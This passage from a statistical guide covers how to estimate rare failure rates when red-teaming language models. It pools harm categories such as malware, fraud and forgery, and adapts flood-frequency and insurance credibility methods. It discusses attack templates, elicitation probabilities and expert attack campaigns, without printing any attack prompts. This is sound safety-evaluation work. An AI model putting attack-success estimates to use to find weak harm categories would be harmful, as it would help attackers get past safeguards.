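When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second prompt from a template fails, given that the first one did. If the twelve malware failures came from twelve different templates, ρ is about zero. If they came from three templates with four failures each, then for each failure, three of the other nine prompts from the same template also failed, and ρ is about 0.33. The tester should therefore count failing templates as well as failing prompts.

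Another method estimates the standard error directly from the groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations for all pairs of questions in the same group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where several questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For malware failures from three templates, the formula raises the standard error from 0.17 to 0.34 percentage points. But it can't estimate correlation in the fraud category, which has only one failure. A tester can pool ρ across categories too, although 24 failures give only a rough estimate.

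The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, also works poorly with so few failures. If three of 200 malware templates failed, about one resample in 20 would contain no failures. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, and that a hierarchical model's estimates of one effect were four times less sensitive to it.

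Kaur describes the design effect as a first-order approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model for confidence bounds. This model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The two methods give very different bounds for a category without failures. Treating 2,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%. Dividing 2,000 by a design effect of 3.7 leaves 541 prompts and a bound of 0.55%. With the same ρ, the beta-binomial model gives 0.35%. The design effect corrects the variance, but the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which clustering changes by a different amount.

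### Six tails worked through

To adapt the index-flood method to elicitation probabilities, the tester can divide −log p by the category's typical value c. The new elicitation score is

−log[(−log p)/c] = −log(−log p) + log c.

Dividing by c adds the same constant to every score in the category and so leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. The index-flood assumption therefore means assuming that all categories have the same tail scale. If the tail follows the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit to each question separately, the scale is the mean excess, which is the average amount by which scores above a threshold exceed it.

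Each category keeps its own threshold. Daouia and colleagues distinguish this assumption from a stronger one, that the extreme quantiles are the same in every sample. The stronger assumption would let a tester merge all the high scores into one list, but prompt categories are unlikely to satisfy it because some topics are easier to misuse than others.

Suppose a tester measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts in each of six new categories. To keep the arithmetic simple, every category has exactly ten scores above −2.5. The mean excess is 0.15 in five categories and 0.30 in the sixth, forgery. For a scale σ, the fitted share of prompts above a score s is

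0.01 × exp[−(s + 2.5)/σ].

Setting this share to 1 in 10,000 gives

s = −2.5 + σ ln 100 = −2.5 + 4.605σ.

Each category contributes ten excesses, so the pooled scale is the plain average, (5 × 0.15 + 0.30)/6 = 0.175. If the categories had different numbers of excesses, the tester would weight each scale by that number, as for tail indices.

| Estimate | Scale | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
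| Forgery, own fit | 0.300 | −1.12 | 4.7% |
| Forgery, partial pooling | 0.198 | −1.59 | 0.75% |
| Any category, full pooling | 0.175 | −1.69 | 0.43% |
| Any other category, own fit | 0.150 | −1.81 | 0.22% |

For forgery, full pooling lowers the probability by a factor of 11. An attacker who tried the prompt at this level ten times would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once under the category's own fit and a 4% chance under the pooled fit.

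The six categories would pass a homogeneity test, so the tester could still pool them. If all six had a scale of 0.175, the largest of their mean excesses would reach 0.30 about 14% of the time. This treats 0.175 as known, although the forgery data raised it. Allowing for that lowers the probability to about 8%, still above the 5% threshold for rejecting homogeneity. Even if forgery's true scale were twice that of the others, a test with ten excesses per category would miss the difference more than half the time.

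Partial pooling helps only a little. The chance variance of a mean excess is 0.175²/10 = 0.00306 and the observed variance is 0.00375, so the credibility factor is Z = 0.00069/0.00375 = 0.18. Forgery's scale moves to 0.175 + 0.18 × 0.125 = 0.198, and its estimated probability is still only a sixth of the value from its own fit.

Forgery's own fit isn't reliable either. A 90% interval for its scale runs from 0.19 to 0.55, which gives an elicitation probability between 0.6% and 39%. We can't tell from the ten excesses or the pool whether forgery is unusual, but we could with more prompts. Another 5,000 would add about 50 excesses, enough to estimate the scale to within about 14%. The new excesses would also be a fair test, because the tester picked forgery for its high value in the old data.

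A score of −2.5 corresponds to an elicitation probability of about five in a million, far too low to measure with 100 answers per prompt. The tester needs either the model's output probabilities or a method designed for rare outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. It directs more of the sampling toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and estimates its probability more efficiently than ordinary sampling.

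### Check the estimates on held-out data

The tester can leave out one category at a time and predict its failure rate from the other five. In the first example, this predicts rates of 0.20% to 0.23% for the five safer categories, which is too high for four of them. The prediction for malware is 0.12%, which is five times too low. The average of the tested categories is therefore a poor predictor of the failure rate in an untested one.

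The tester can check the weights by running new prompts in the same categories. These should come from new templates, because a reused template that happens to produce unusually many or few failures would skew both runs in the same direction. Suppose the tester writes 2,000 new prompts per category, each from its own template, and finds 3, 1, 2, 4, 2 and 9 failures, in the order of the table. If an estimate predicts λ failures in a category and the new run has k, its score for that category is k ln λ − λ. The estimate with the highest total across categories is the best.

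| Estimate from the first run | Total score |
|---|---|
| Full pooling, 0.20% for every category | 5.1 |
| Partial pooling, Z = 0.10 | 6.3 |
| Own rates | 7.6 |
| Partial pooling, Z = 0.76 | 8.6 |

A difference of 1 makes the new counts 2.7 times as probable under one set of estimates as under the other. The new run is therefore fairly strong evidence against full pooling, but it does not clearly distinguish between own rates and partial pooling. Most of the evidence again comes from malware, whose nine failures in nine templates show that its high rate was not due to chance results in a few templates. The tester should now combine the two runs.

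Testers often choose a model using data they already have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which few participants completed the laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted a range of models, chose a partial-pooling model by cross-validation, and estimated that access to a language model multiplied completion of the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They label the analysis post hoc. Cross-validation guards against overfitting, but it cannot show whether the researchers would have chosen the same analysis before seeing the data.

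Scoring tail estimates is harder, because the log score becomes infinitely bad if an estimate is exactly zero and a failure occurs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a very small constant. The tester chooses α. At 1.5, underestimating by a factor of 11 costs the same as overestimating by that factor. At 2, underestimating costs about five times as much. In experiments on small language models, the best estimation method changed with this choice, so the tester should fix α before comparing methods. The loss also requires the true probabilities, so it suits held-out categories where the tester has enough data to measure them well.

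### Report own and pooled estimates together

A pooled estimate reported alone doesn't show how little the category's own record contributed. For fraud, a useful report would give one failure in 2,000 prompts from 200 templates, a rate of 0.05%, and a 95% upper bound of 0.24% if the prompts are independent. It would then give the pooled estimates: 0.086% with all six categories, 0.12% without malware, and 0.18% with a template correlation of 0.3. The pooled estimate changes by about a factor of two with the assumptions, but all three values are below the upper bound from fraud's own record.

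Kaur proposes a reporting template with one entry per harm category. Each entry gives the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation, and bounds with and without a correction for clustering. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. A pooled estimate also needs Z and a list of the pooled categories.

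If one category is unusual, the report should show how far pooling moved it. With ρ = 0.3, pooling lowers the malware estimate from 0.60% to 0.24%. Limited translation would restrict the move to, say, half a standard error (0.17 percentage points after the correction for templates), leaving the estimate at 0.43%. Limiting the move is safer in a report meant to find dangerous categories.

To get error bounds on tail estimates, the tester can simulate the whole procedure, as Hosking's software does for floods. The manual's example simulates a homogeneous region and describes the resulting bounds as optimistic, so a tester should let the tail scale vary between the simulated categories.

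An overall failure rate should weight each category by its share of real use. Suppose malware is 1% of real use and the other five categories share the rest equally. The weighted average is then 0.125% using the categories' own failure rates and 0.143% using the pooled estimates (with Z = 0.76). Partial pooling leaves the overall rate unchanged only for the test's mix of prompts, so the categories' own rates are the better starting point for a different mix.

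### When not to pool and when to sample more

Pooling adds little when a category has many more independent prompts than K. It is also a poor choice when the tester knows that a category fails for its own reasons, such as a tool that only those prompts can use. Fewer than four categories provide too little data to estimate the between-category variance, so K has to come from earlier models or from judgement.

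If no category has a failure, the data give no estimate of the variance between categories and cannot show whether the categories share one failure rate. The tester should report each category's own upper bound and not apply the smaller upper bound for the whole mix to any single category.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session. The same restriction applies to the formulas here, because an agent that keeps a memory or works through many linked steps violates the assumption of independent trials.

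More testing is better than pooling when additional prompts are easy to run and the pooled estimate depends on an assumption the tester cannot check. New templates usually add more information than new variations of existing ones. With ρ = 0.3, 541 prompts, each from a different template, estimate a rate as precisely as 2,000 prompts made from ten variations of each of 200 templates.

Automatic stopping rules need care because they can miss prompts that fail only occasionally. Pilditch's method stops sampling prompts whose answers are consistent and samples the uncertain ones more. But a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of giving five safe answers in a row, and would then look consistent. A ranking by prompt features, like that of Broadwater and Broadwater, can help decide which of these prompts to sample further.

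Testing for very rare failures soon requires an impractical number of clean prompts. Pooling does not remove this limit, because it only replaces the missing prompts with an assumption about other categories.

A better attack can provide more evidence than a larger test. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring them for a real campaign requires models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

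### Known failures and their signs in prompt data

| Failure in floods or insurance | Sign in prompt data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts choose rivers by their floods | Someone drew or changed the categories after seeing the failures | Test the grouping on fresh prompts |
| A pool includes rivers that are too different | Predictions for a held-out category miss by a wide margin | Estimate that category separately, or find a better grouping |
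| One storm floods many gauges | The same template or phrasing fails in several categories | Count templates, use different ones in each category, and widen the error bounds |
| Floods have different causes | Failures in one category are of clearly different kinds, such as role-play attacks and plain mistakes | Estimate each kind separately and combine the results |
| A flood exceeds anything in the pool | A new prompt is far more dangerous than the forecast for the worst one | Refit the tail with more prompts and search for similar ones |
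| One large claim changes every premium | Z changes sharply when the tester removes one category or template | Report both results and collect more data where they disagree |
| Too few classes | The between-variance is negative, or changes greatly between runs | Take K from earlier models, or report own rates with bounds |
| Pooling hides an unusual class | A category's pooled estimate is far below its own rate | Limit the move and test the category further |
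| Quiet decades before a hurricane | No category has any failures | Report bounds and try stronger attacks |
| Fire classes used for wind damage | Failures follow the wording of prompts more than their topic | Group by wording and confirm on fresh prompts |
| Rivers and risks change over time | The developer has released a new version or new safeguards | Rerun the old prompts, add new ones, and reduce the weight on old results |
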